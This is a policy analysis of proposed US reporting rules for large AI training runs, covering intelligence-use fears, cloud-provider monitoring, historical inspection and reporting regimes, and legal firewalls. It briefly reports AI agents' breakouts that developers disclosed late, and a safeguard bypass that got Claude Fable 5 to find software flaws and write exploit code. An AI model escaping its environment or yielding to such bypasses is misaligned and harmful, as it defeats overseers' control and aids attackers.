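Britain lobbied behind the scenes. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that UK AISI would keep its early access. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's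 *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

This dispute was over access that Washington withheld from an ally, and none of the British statements mentioned American spying. It is therefore not direct evidence for critics' fear that intelligence use will lead allies to withhold information from Washington, but it is evidence about bargaining power. Britain needs the models of American companies, so it stayed close to Washington even when it had reason to be offended. A government in that position would probably tolerate some intelligence use of reports about its own laboratories, though it might ask for limits in return, as the EU did over American access to the SWIFT network's records of bank transfers.

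Over a longer period, the same dependence can push a government the other way. Earlier in 2026 the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Each such episode strengthens the argument within allied governments for building their own computing capacity, which would eventually let their laboratories train models outside American reporting rules. Here too the complaint is about losing access, which a promise to keep reports from the NSA wouldn't address.

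### The American-Chinese dialogue

CBS News reported that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel, which is a limited precedent for reporting between rivals. A government that uses such a channel to warn the other about an out-of-control AI system can choose what to reveal, and need not say who trained the system or on how many chips. China can therefore accept such a channel and still refuse to let its laboratories tell the United States about training runs. The United States issued its November restrictions on computing power as another summit between the two presidents approached.

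### The UN inspectors in Iraq

The closest historical case of intelligence use damaging an inspection system is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM). The Security Council created it in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear weapons. The Council promised to lift its embargo on Iraqi exports, mainly oil, once Iraq had disarmed, so in principle Iraq had much to gain from cooperating.

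UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, and it needed help from governments because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents. Governments lent it inspectors and gave it tips, and the United States flew U-2 reconnaissance planes on its behalf. As a result, intelligence officers from several countries worked inside or alongside the inspection teams.

The commission moved closer to espionage in 1996. Iraqi security units were moving material out of buildings shortly before inspectors arrived, so UNSCOM began to listen to their radio traffic with scanners. Coe and Vaynman stressed that these units also guarded Saddam. Inspectors could record the signals but needed foreign agencies to decode and translate them. In 1998 American intelligence took over the eavesdropping with its own equipment. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had run much of this work, later complained that UNSCOM no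 longer controlled what the Americans collected and no longer received all of it.

On 6 January 1999 the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to gather intelligence for its own purposes. According to the Post, advisers to Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, believed the eavesdropping had served American efforts to undermine Saddam's government. The US government replied that it had helped UNSCOM to find weapons. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who led the commission, denied that it had spied for any country.

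A second report in the Post, on 2 March, described spying that was harder to explain as help for the inspectors. Without telling UNSCOM, American intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from the cameras UNSCOM used to monitor Iraq's weapons factories. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications.

Cooperation had already ended by then. In August 1998 Iraq stopped new inspections, and on 31 October it also stopped the monitoring of known sites. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes, but Butler reported in December that it was still obstructing his teams. The inspectors left on 16 December, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of bombing, and Iraq never let UNSCOM return. The newspaper reports came afterwards, so they cannot have caused the break, though earlier suspicion of what they described might have.

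People who blame the spying can point out that Iraq had complained of it for years. Iraq expelled the commission's American inspectors in November 1997 and blocked a team led by Ritter in January 1998, calling him a spy. The later reports showed that the general complaint had substance. The December bombing also hit security service buildings, including some that inspectors had visited, so an Iraqi official could reasonably have concluded that inspections helped the Americans choose targets.

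Others blame Iraq's resistance to inspections on its own aims. Iraqi forces held inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days in September 1991, well before the eavesdropping began, and Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, concluded in 2004 that Saddam's first aim was to end the sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons later. A government with that plan would have resisted thorough inspections even if it had trusted the inspectors.

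In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said she did not agree that the sanctions on Iraq should end if it met its disarmament obligations. That gave Iraqi leaders even less reason to endure inspections, since the sanctions might never be lifted. The United States, the inspectors' most powerful supporter, also wanted those leaders out of power.

A mixed explanation fits the record better than either side's version. Iraq cheated and obstructed inspectors before UNSCOM started eavesdropping, so intelligence use did not create its hostility. But the spying gave Iraq another reason to refuse cooperation and helped it present refusal as self-defence. It also did lasting damage to UNSCOM. The Security Council replaced the commission in December 1999, and the new body employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments. Even so, Iraq kept the new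 body out until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade.

UNSCOM also depended on the agencies that exploited it. It could not decode Iraqi signals itself, so it let others do it and lost control of the results. A testing body that needs the NSA to interpret a training-run report could end up in a similar position, even if both start with good intentions.

### How far these cases apply to training-run reports

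Unlike Iraq, which could not choose another inspector, a foreign laboratory can rent computing power elsewhere, so it may leave quietly instead of obstructing as Iraq did. Officials would see only that fewer foreign names appeared in the reports. A laboratory should also be easier to reassure, because it has less to fear than Iraq, where a leak could have led to the leader's death. The closest parallel with Iraq is the effect of discovery. If a newspaper revealed that an agency had secretly used safety reports to plan break-ins, foreign companies would have little reason to trust later promises from the same government.

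After the Snowden disclosures, customers weighed a useful service against the risk of surveillance, and they mostly kept the service. A reporting rule would present a similar choice, which suggests that it would have a small effect on companies in friendly countries as long as American clouds remain larger and better than the alternatives. Chinese laboratories are more like the customers that agencies want to watch, but it is harder to draw conclusions from their behavior because export controls and chip shortages were already pushing them offshore.

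Foreign customers therefore seem unlikely to leave in large numbers. Those that left would probably be laboratories with ties to rival governments, and most of these laboratories already have strong reasons to avoid American providers. Intelligence use might drive away a few more of them, and a firewall would win back only those that fear spying more than penalties or a sudden loss of access. Even a few losses could matter to safety officials, because one unreported run by a careless laboratory may be more dangerous than dozens of reported runs by ordinary companies.

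## Whether cloud providers and developers report fully

A foreign laboratory that stays with an American cloud appears in the government's files only if its provider reports it. A provider may fail to report because it can't see what the customer is computing, because it would rather not know, or because it knows and fears the consequences of reporting. Each cause needs a different remedy. Better measurement helps a provider that can't see, and penalties for deliberate ignorance press one that avoids looking. A firewall against intelligence use helps only if the provider is withholding reports because it fears that use.

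Developers can easily see their own training runs, so if their reports are late or lack detail, the more likely reasons are weak internal monitoring or worry about the consequences.

### What a provider can see

A provider has to measure what it sells, so its billing records show which chips a customer booked, how many, and for how long. From these it can work out the largest run the customer could have carried out. A customer that rents 50,000 H100s for 30 days could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed, but only about 5 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. If the threshold were 10^26, the provider could not tell from the bill alone whether the run had crossed it.

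A cloud provider can measure network traffic without reading its contents, and this can help show what kind of work the chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, each handles part of the job, and they must combine their results before the next step. This produces regular bursts of heavy traffic inside the cluster, with little going in or out. A model that answers the public's questions instead receives many small requests from outside, and their number rises and falls with the users' day.

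Power readings show how hard the chips are working. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that thousands of chips would pause together, for example to save a copy of the model, and that the data centre's power use could change by tens of megawatts. A provider that sees weeks of near-constant load with sudden, synchronised dips has good reason to suspect a large training run.

| Provider's data | What it can learn | What can mislead it |
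|---|---|---|
| Bookings and bills | Type and number of chips, dates, who pays | The customer splits the work between accounts, resellers or rival clouds |
| Network traffic | Whether thousands of chips share one job | Scientific simulations can look similar; training spread over several sites needs less traffic |
| Power | How hard and how steadily the chips work | Some operators run dummy calculations to smooth the swings |
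| Data and code | The model's purpose, size and training material | Encryption and contracts usually keep the provider out |

Customers pay for confidentiality, and large ones often rent bare machines and install all the software themselves. They can encrypt their data in storage and in transit. The H100 chip also has a mode designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading what the chip is processing. A provider in this position doesn't know how many parameters the model has, what data it is trained on or what it can do.

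Encryption hides how dangerous a model is much better than it hides the size of a training run. A provider could report the customer, the dates and a rough range for the number of operations without opening any files. It could not tell whether the model might help with cyberattacks, which was the other half of BIS's definition. Reinforcement learning makes even the size harder to judge, because a model generating practice answers can look from outside like a model serving customers.

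Cloud providers have complained to BIS that they cannot monitor workloads. The complaint is fair about what the workloads contain, but it overstates the difficulty of judging their size. It is strongest when customers buy through a foreign reseller, because the provider may then see only one large account.

### When a provider would rather not know

BIS expected some providers to avoid learning the facts, so its January draft let officials treat wilful avoidance as a sign of "knowledge". According to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024), a provider could also have knowledge of a future transaction if it was aware of a high probability that the transaction would happen.

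If a cloud provider's sales manager sees a foreign AI company book 60,000 linked chips for three months and tells colleagues not to ask why, BIS could treat the provider as knowing, since it already has the warning signs. The case is harder if the provider never built a tool that would have flagged the booking, because it may not have avoided any particular fact, even though it avoided gathering facts in general. The draft partly filled this gap by requiring providers to describe their detection tools to the department each year.

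BIS considered going further and asked for comments on which red flags should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*. Under such a presumption, a provider that saw the listed signs would have to explain why it had not reported, and officials would not have to prove what its staff were thinking. For foreign resellers, the draft also covered what a provider should have known. Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed rulemaking by US Department of Commerce introduces new obligations* notes that a provider would have 30 days to drop a reseller once it had "actual or constructive knowledge" that the reseller had not fixed its failings.

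These rules would make deliberate ignorance risky, but they would also require closer monitoring. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* described the monitoring obligations as significant. Because the reporting requirement included transactions that only "could result" in a covered model, a provider unsure about a booking would probably report it to be safe.

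In an invented example, a provider has sold $50 million of computing, so a civil fine of twice the transaction could reach $100 million. The provider thinks there is a 1% chance that the run is covered and, if it is, a 1% chance that BIS would discover the omission and impose the full fine. Its expected fine for not reporting is therefore $10,000. If a report costs $1,000 in staff time, the provider files. But if it expects $10 million in profit from the customer and thinks reporting adds a 1% chance that the customer will leave, it also expects to lose $100,000 by filing, which gives it a reason to stay silent. The same penalty can therefore produce too many reports on small customers and too few on valuable ones.

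### Suspicious-activity reports by banks

American banks have long had a similar duty. A bank must generally file a suspicious-activity report within 30 days of detecting a transaction of $5,000 or more that it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect is linked to crime. Banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits by customers it reports, although courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The law also forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. These rules address the bank's fears of being sued and of losing business, two of its main reasons for not reporting.

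Banks have continued to file reports in enormous numbers even though many agencies read them. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, keeps the reports in a database that the FBI, tax investigators and hundreds of other federal, state and local bodies can search. American intelligence agencies also have a statutory right to request them.

Banks file so many reports partly because they fear regulators. A useless report seldom hurts a bank, but missing an important one can bring a heavy penalty, so compliance staff often file defensively. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, 19 institutions had filed about 640,000 reports in a year. Among those that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. That figure understates the reports' value, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The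 institute also had a stake in the result, since it wanted lighter rules. In the economist Előd Takáts's model of banks "crying wolf", fines above a certain level make reports less informative, because banks report almost everything and investigators can't tell which cases the banks consider serious.

Penalties deter banks from ignoring suspicious transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. Prosecutors found that the bank's automatic monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for six years. BIS's knowledge standard was meant to catch similar conduct by cloud providers, but the case also shows that a large company can leave most of its business unmonitored decades after a reporting duty takes effect.

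The banks' record is good evidence that a company will report on its customers even when intelligence agencies can read the reports. It is weaker evidence about developers, who would be reporting on themselves. It also applies imperfectly to cloud customers. A money launderer may never learn that the bank has filed a report, but a foreign laboratory would know from the published rule that every run above the threshold produces one, even if the provider said nothing.

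BIS would also struggle to offer the kind of immunity that banks have. One objection is that providers would violate the Stored Communications Act by obeying BIS. Congress could settle that objection much more securely than a regulation could.

### Cyber-threat sharing

A voluntary scheme, Automated Indicator Sharing, has fared worse. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, runs it under the 2015 information-sharing act. Companies and public bodies use it to exchange machine-readable signs of an attack, such as the internet address of a server that spreads malware, and receive legal protection for sharing.

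The number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 56%, from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, its lowest level since 2017, according to the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General, as quoted by the cybersecurity news site The Record. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% over the same period.

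One reason given was that CISA had done too little to recruit and keep participants. CISA also attributed part of the fall in indicators to a federal partner that had stopped contributing because of security concerns, so losing one large contributor had a big effect on the total. The SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, observed that the criticism depended heavily on the two headline figures. A service with fewer participants could still be useful if those remaining sent better information.

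But DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, even though CISA reported 13% more non-federal participants and over 15% more federal ones in those years. A company has little reason to keep sending data if it gets little useful information back.

Intelligence access and legal protection both existed before the decline, and neither changed in a way that would explain it. The act already allowed federal agencies other than CISA to receive the indicators, subject to limits on use, while companies were still joining. Companies later left despite having immunity. This doesn't prove that companies were unconcerned about spying, since those most concerned may never have joined, but it makes neglect a better explanation for the departures.

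The scheme's future was still uncertain three years after the low point. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) found that the agency had met the act's requirements but had not finished planning for the service's continued use. A separate inspectors' review judged sharing under the act "adequate" but found significant barriers. Mondaq's legal analysis, *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain*, draws a lesson for newer reporting duties, noting that companies want to know what each report will be used for and whether the agencies can use it well.

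### Late disclosure and the turn towards liability limits

The most recent evidence about companies that must report on themselves comes from how AI developers handled incidents in 2026. OpenAI and others disclosed some agents' breakouts weeks or months late. The delays alone don't show concealment, because a company may need time to notice or understand what an agent did. The cases that outsiders discovered first are more troubling, though they too could result from poor monitoring.

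Companies can also be forthcoming once an incident is public. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking the government's testing framework, notes that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. Two outside evaluators invited by OpenAI published their own analysis the same day. By then, Hugging Face and the public already knew about the attack, so OpenAI could no longer keep it quiet.

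In October the Super Intelligence Force demanded that companies report and immediately correct rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. Stan quotes the force's leaders as warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". They did not specify the consequences, and the force's first official meeting produced no new rules.

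The emphasis changed on 12 November, when officials at a White House meeting of the force recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, relaying Bloomberg, attributes this to an unnamed official. The official said that the standards that agencies had used to justify regulatory action after cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. According to CNA, the options discussed for operators of critical infrastructure also aimed to remove the fear of legal consequences.

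The proposal suggests that officials had come to see the government's power to punish companies as an obstacle to reporting. One of the force's vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which had begun preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. A company that reports an incident to the force is therefore also reporting it to the head of an agency that may sue it.

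How much the proposal would help depends on its details. An agency can promise not to pursue a company itself, but it usually can't stop customers or shareholders from suing. A one-year promise is also of limited use to a company whose incident may take more than a year to investigate. If the protection covered the failure as well as the report, companies would have less reason to prevent incidents. A narrower rule would protect a company from penalties based on its prompt report but leave it responsible for harm that officials could prove by other means.

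Congress faces a related decision on whether to renew the 2015 information-sharing act, which lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again in December 2026. Protect Democracy's complaint quotes a senior official who said at the launch of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The official was promoting both the programme and the renewal, but here, as in the November proposal, the government expected companies to share less if sharing could lead to legal trouble.

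### The directive to Anthropic

In June 2026 the government showed how quickly information about a model could lead to enforcement. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version built on the same model, to a few partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to block both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not immediately check users' nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide.

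In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic complained that the letter did not give specific details of the national-security concern. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did cite a general concern that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed.

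#### What prompted it

The public evidence suggests that Amazon's findings prompted the directive, and no source shows that anything Anthropic had told the government did. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government's discovery of a report by Amazon researchers was the trigger. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government similarly credited a "trusted partner", which CNN identified as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

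Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for its view of the model, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* leaves open whether Amazon was answering a request or testing on its own initiative. The article also cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the bypass. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company.

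Anthropic had shared a good deal before the launch. It had worked with the US government and UK AISI to test the safeguards, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release. Officials may have combined what they learned then with Amazon's findings. Nothing public confirms this, but outsiders can't rule it out because the officials have not published their reasoning.

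*Investor and Informant*, from the newsletter aicentral (2026), reports that Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic, supplied most of its cloud computing and sold competing models. It also reports that at least five other companies contacted officials. Amazon's findings could still be correct, but a cloud provider that reports on a customer may also be its rival, and the customer will not see the report as a neutral safety measure.

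#### The dispute and the lifting

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company's position said Anthropic had 90 minutes to remove the models and no earlier notice of a national-security threat. White House officials said they had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company, and one called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Anthropic also argued that the bypass was narrow. It later tested several less capable models and found that all of them could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

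The legal basis was new as well. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, Mondaq, 2026) explains that the department relied on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users. In three earlier opinions, BIS had told companies that remote access to software was generally not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Anyone deciding what to tell the department now had to consider that officials might use the information under powers nobody had expected them to have.

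On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Access returned on 1 July. He wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to inform the government of any malicious activity (The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*). The company itself promised to notify officials of significant bypasses and misuse, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.

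Enforcement therefore led Anthropic to promise more reporting. Other developers could reasonably decide to tell the government less, since Anthropic's cooperation before launch had not protected it. But because the damaging information came from another company, they could also conclude that a developer that kept quiet might still face a directive and would have less chance to put its own case first.

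### Which fear matters most

Fear of enforcement probably matters most, with fear of legal liability close behind. The directive showed developers that they could lose a leading product within hours, and Chinese laboratories abroad had also reacted more to American restrictions than to surveillance. In its November proposals, the government treated legal consequences as the obstacle to reporting. The two fears overlap, because a regulator's penalty may encourage private lawsuits and a lawsuit may uncover facts that interest a regulator.

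There is less evidence about trade secrets. Industry groups asked BIS for secure storage and narrower reports, and companies had good commercial reasons to want them. But they accepted some reporting, and the record contains no case of a company withholding a training-run report to protect a secret. The concern would probably grow if officials demanded details of training methods or raw test results instead of names and totals.

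The evidence that companies would report less is weakest for intelligence use. Banks file millions of reports even though intelligence agencies can request them, and the fall in cyber-threat sharing has more ordinary explanations. Few developers have said publicly that they would report less because the NSA or another agency might read their reports. Others might still expect to report less, particularly if they have many foreign customers, but a company has little to gain from telling the government that it distrusts its intelligence agencies.

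The fears are also hard to separate when the same officials can do all the things companies fear. Lutnick justified an export control by citing foreign military intelligence, and the Director of National Intelligence now leads the body that wants incident reports. A firewall would leave the stronger deterrent to full reporting in place if it kept reports from intelligence analysts but let BIS use them against the company that filed them.

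## Whether US law can confine a report to safety uses

The government can keep a report secret from the public and still share it internally. If a developer sends BIS a notice of its next training run and BIS marks it confidential, BIS will refuse a journalist's request for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act doesn't determine whether an intelligence analyst can see the notice, because it governs only what agencies must release to the public. To keep the analyst from seeing the notice, or from using it to plan surveillance, Congress or BIS would have to limit what officials may do with the report. No such limit would have applied to reports under either of BIS's 2024 proposals.

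### The Defense Production Act

The developers' proposal is based on the confidentiality clause in Section 705(d). The clause, printed in the U.S. Code under *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, covers information that the president deems confidential or that a company asks to keep confidential. Nobody may publish or disclose this information unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". A wilful breach carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

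Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential information* (2015), BIS treats every survey answer as confidential without a company having to request it. But the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, the export-control agency, now holds the president's power over disclosure and can lift a report's confidentiality by finding that national defence requires it. Neither the clause nor the regulation requires the Under Secretary to give reasons, warn the company or ask a judge.

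Lawyers could disagree about whether giving a report to the NSA counts as disclosing it. On a strict reading it does, because Congress forbade officials to publish or disclose the information, and "disclose" would add little to "publish" if it meant only telling the public.

The history of the clause gives some support to a looser reading. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of information the Office of Price Stabilization had collected "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. A lawyer for BIS could argue that Congress named other agencies when it wanted to keep them out, but did not name them in the general clause. Congress struck out the paragraph in 1992, decades after the office had closed, so the deletion is weak evidence either way. Congress distinguished public disclosure from sharing within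 government more clearly in another section of the same chapter of the U.S. Code, *Exemption from disclosure*, which bars officials from making certain filings public but lets them give the filings to other parts of the government for national-security purposes.

Even on the strict reading, the Under Secretary, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can approve the transfer. The act's definition of national defence, which BIS quoted in its proposal, includes military production, homeland security and "any directly related activity". Foreign intelligence is not on the list, but an official could easily connect it with something on it. Section 705(d) therefore does not bar the transfer of a report to an intelligence agency, though it may require the Under Secretary's approval.

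The clause does not restrict what the agency does with the report after receiving it. Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin, and make sure that no other agency already has adequate data, but Congress did not limit later use to that purpose. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, BIS also sends companies a letter about each survey that explains how the results will help the government. A company could quote the letter in a complaint, but explaining one use does not commit the agency to refusing others.

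Congress did restrict one use of what officials learn. Section 710 of the Defense Production Act forbids them to use it to speculate on commodity exchanges. FEMA's *Defense Production Act 2018* (2020) lists the section under a heading that includes "Use of Confidential Information by Employees".

Section 705 is also temporary, so the confidentiality clause could lapse together with the power to collect reports. A neighbouring section preserves prosecutions for offences committed before the powers end, but it does not clearly cover an official who discloses an old report afterwards.

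### The cloud proposal

Reports under the proposal on foreign customers would have had weaker protection. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so section 705(d) would not have applied, and that act has no comparable confidentiality clause. BIS's draft also did not limit how the department itself could use the reports.

More general laws would have filled part of the gap. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal official to reveal a company's trade secrets or business data without legal authority, and a convicted official can be jailed for up to a year and loses the job. The Act would punish an official who sold a customer's details to a rival, but it would probably do little to stop a transfer to an intelligence agency, because the department would describe the transfer as authorised official business.

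The Commerce Department limits the use of some trade data. When a company ships chips abroad, it files electronic export information, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* reserves "solely for official purposes as authorized by the Secretary of Commerce". Under the regulation, official purposes do not include giving the data to a foreign government, or to the tax service for matters unrelated to export control. This is a loose limit, since the Secretary could authorise intelligence use. BIS's draft did not include even this limit for reports on foreign customers who rent the same chips.

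### Rules on US persons

The rules that bind intelligence agencies give American developers some protection. Under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, an agency may collect, keep or pass on information about a "US person" only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, and companies incorporated in the United States that are not directed and controlled by a foreign government, so OpenAI and Anthropic would qualify.

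The NSA could not take a developer's quarterly notice just to learn about the company's plans. It would need a permitted purpose, such as counterintelligence, and signs that a foreign service was trying to steal the company's weights would probably be enough. The order also permits agencies to collect foreign intelligence that concerns corporations. An agency might argue that it needs to know an American laboratory's progress to judge how far behind a foreign one is. That would be a strained reading of the rule, because the agency would be studying an American company whose own conduct had no foreign element.

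When agencies circulate intelligence, they usually replace an American company's name with a phrase such as "a US company" unless the reader needs to know the name. This would hide little here, because BIS expected at most 15 companies to report. A description of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in Texas might fit only one of them.

These rules give foreign laboratories almost no protection, because the agencies' job is to learn about foreigners. President Biden gave foreigners some safeguards in Executive Order 14086 of October 2022. He forbade agencies to collect foreign trade secrets through signals intelligence for the commercial benefit of American companies, and he let individuals in approved countries take complaints to a special review court. But the ban doesn't cover a report that a cloud provider files with BIS, because the report is not signals intelligence. The complaints procedure was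 only for individuals, and China was not an approved country.

Presidents made these rules and can change them without Congress. Executive Order 12333 also gives companies no right to sue if an agency ignores it.

### Two laws that limit use

Congress has set firmer limits on the use of other kinds of information. The 2015 information-sharing act lists the purposes for which federal agencies may use the signs of cyberattack that companies send them, and expressly forbids any other use. The permitted purposes include cybersecurity, finding the source of a threat, and responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. Agencies may also use the information to protect children and to prosecute certain crimes, including computer fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. With narrow exceptions, regulators may not use it to punish a company's lawful activities.

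The act's intended recipients include the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The act restricts how they use the information they receive. A similar law on training-run reports could give safety officials the NSA's expertise while restricting how the NSA uses the reports. The act itself would not cover such a report, because a customer's name and an operation count are not signs of an attack.

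The act's future is uncertain. After the lapse in autumn 2025, Congress extended it twice, the second time to 30 September 2026, according to Protect Democracy. In August the Senate passed a stopgap budget bill that would have extended it to 11 December, while the House passed one without an extension. On 12 November CNA reported that the act was due to expire in December, so Congress had evidently extended it again briefly.

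If the act expires, its limits will still protect information that companies shared before then, because Congress wrote an exception for it. Information shared later will get neither the limits nor the legal immunity. Section 705(d) has no such exception for earlier reports.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and re-enacted in 2018, sets stricter rules for federal statistics. If an agency promises confidentiality and collects information for exclusively statistical purposes, its staff may use it only for those purposes. They may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other purpose without the informed consent of the person or company concerned. The ban covers use in regulation, law enforcement and anything else that affects a particular respondent's rights or benefits. An official who wilfully makes a forbidden disclosure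 commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000.

BIS could not collect training-run reports under that law and still use them for safety. An official who reads that a laboratory is about to train a very large model has to contact the laboratory and arrange tests, which is not a statistical purpose. The law would suit a narrower task, such as publishing how many large runs took place in a year. Congress could copy the law's structure but replace "statistical" with a short list of safety purposes.

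### The parts of a strong firewall

No single American law contains everything that a firewall for these reports would need, but most of the parts exist somewhere.

| Part | What it would mean for training-run reports | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Named purposes | Officials may identify large runs, contact the laboratory, arrange tests and follow up on the results | The list in the 2015 information-sharing act |
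| Bar on transfer | No copy, extract or conclusion leaves the safety office unless an exception applies | The statistics law's ban on identifiable disclosure |
| Logs | The office records who opened each report, when and why | The tax code's duty to keep records of disclosures |
| Outside audit | Somebody independent of the office checks the logs and tells Congress what they show | Inspectors general review sharing under the 2015 act every two years |
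| Penalties | Wilful misuse is a serious crime, and the injured company can sue | Five years in prison under the statistics law; damages under the tax code |
| Emergency rule | A named official may release one report to meet a specific threat, for a limited time | The 2015 act's provision for threats of death or serious harm |

The permitted purposes have to be narrow, because an agency could justify almost any intelligence use if Congress listed "national security" among them. The bar on transfer also has to cover conclusions drawn from reports. Otherwise, an analyst who hears that a certain reseller is worth watching can begin surveillance without seeing the report itself.

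Auditing access to the notices should be easy, at least for those from domestic developers. If 15 companies each filed four notices a year, the office would receive 60. An auditor could review every instance of access, rather than a sample that might miss the improper ones.

Restricting the use of reports within BIS would be harder, because a ban on transfers between agencies would not stop BIS from sharing a report with its own export-licensing staff. Congress would have to extend the ban to those staff to ease companies' fear of enforcement.

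An emergency rule might let the head of the safety office release a single report to an intelligence agency for seven days, for example if the agency says that a certain company is a front for a weapons laboratory and the office finds that company in the report. An independent reviewer would then either confirm the decision or order the agency to delete its copy, and Congress would learn of the release within a month. The exact periods matter less than having an official the agency can reach who can decide the same day.

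### Census records in the Second World War

A later Congress can remove any limit that an earlier one set. When the United States entered the Second World War, census law already restricted people's answers to statistical use. In early 1942 the Census Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, down to single blocks in some cities, and the army used the counts to plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. The bureau could regard the counts as ordinary statistics because they contained no names.

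In March 1942, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the Secretary of Commerce give any of the department's records, including the bureau's, to another agency if its head requested them in writing for use in the war. In August 1943, the Treasury asked on behalf of the Secret Service for details of Japanese Americans in the Washington area. The bureau supplied the names and addresses of 79 people within about a week. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published the evidence in 2007.

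Criminal penalties could not have prevented this, because Congress had made the release lawful. Total war is an extreme case, and the provision ended in 1947, but a government in a military crisis with China would want to know about every large Chinese training run on American machines, and Congress might well give it access to the reports. Early deletion would protect a laboratory better than a stronger promise of confidentiality, because a later law cannot release a report that the office has already destroyed.

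The block counts also show that removing names may not be enough. If only one company trains large models in a county, the county's total is that company's figure.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

In the tax case, the executive branch got around a limit that Congress had left in place. Congress tightened section 6103 of the tax code in 1976, after President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against its opponents. The section bars the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from disclosing taxpayer information unless the code allows it. One exception lets other agencies request some information for non-tax criminal investigations.

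In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed to use this exception to find people suspected of immigration crimes, such as staying after a final order to leave. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) later asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000.

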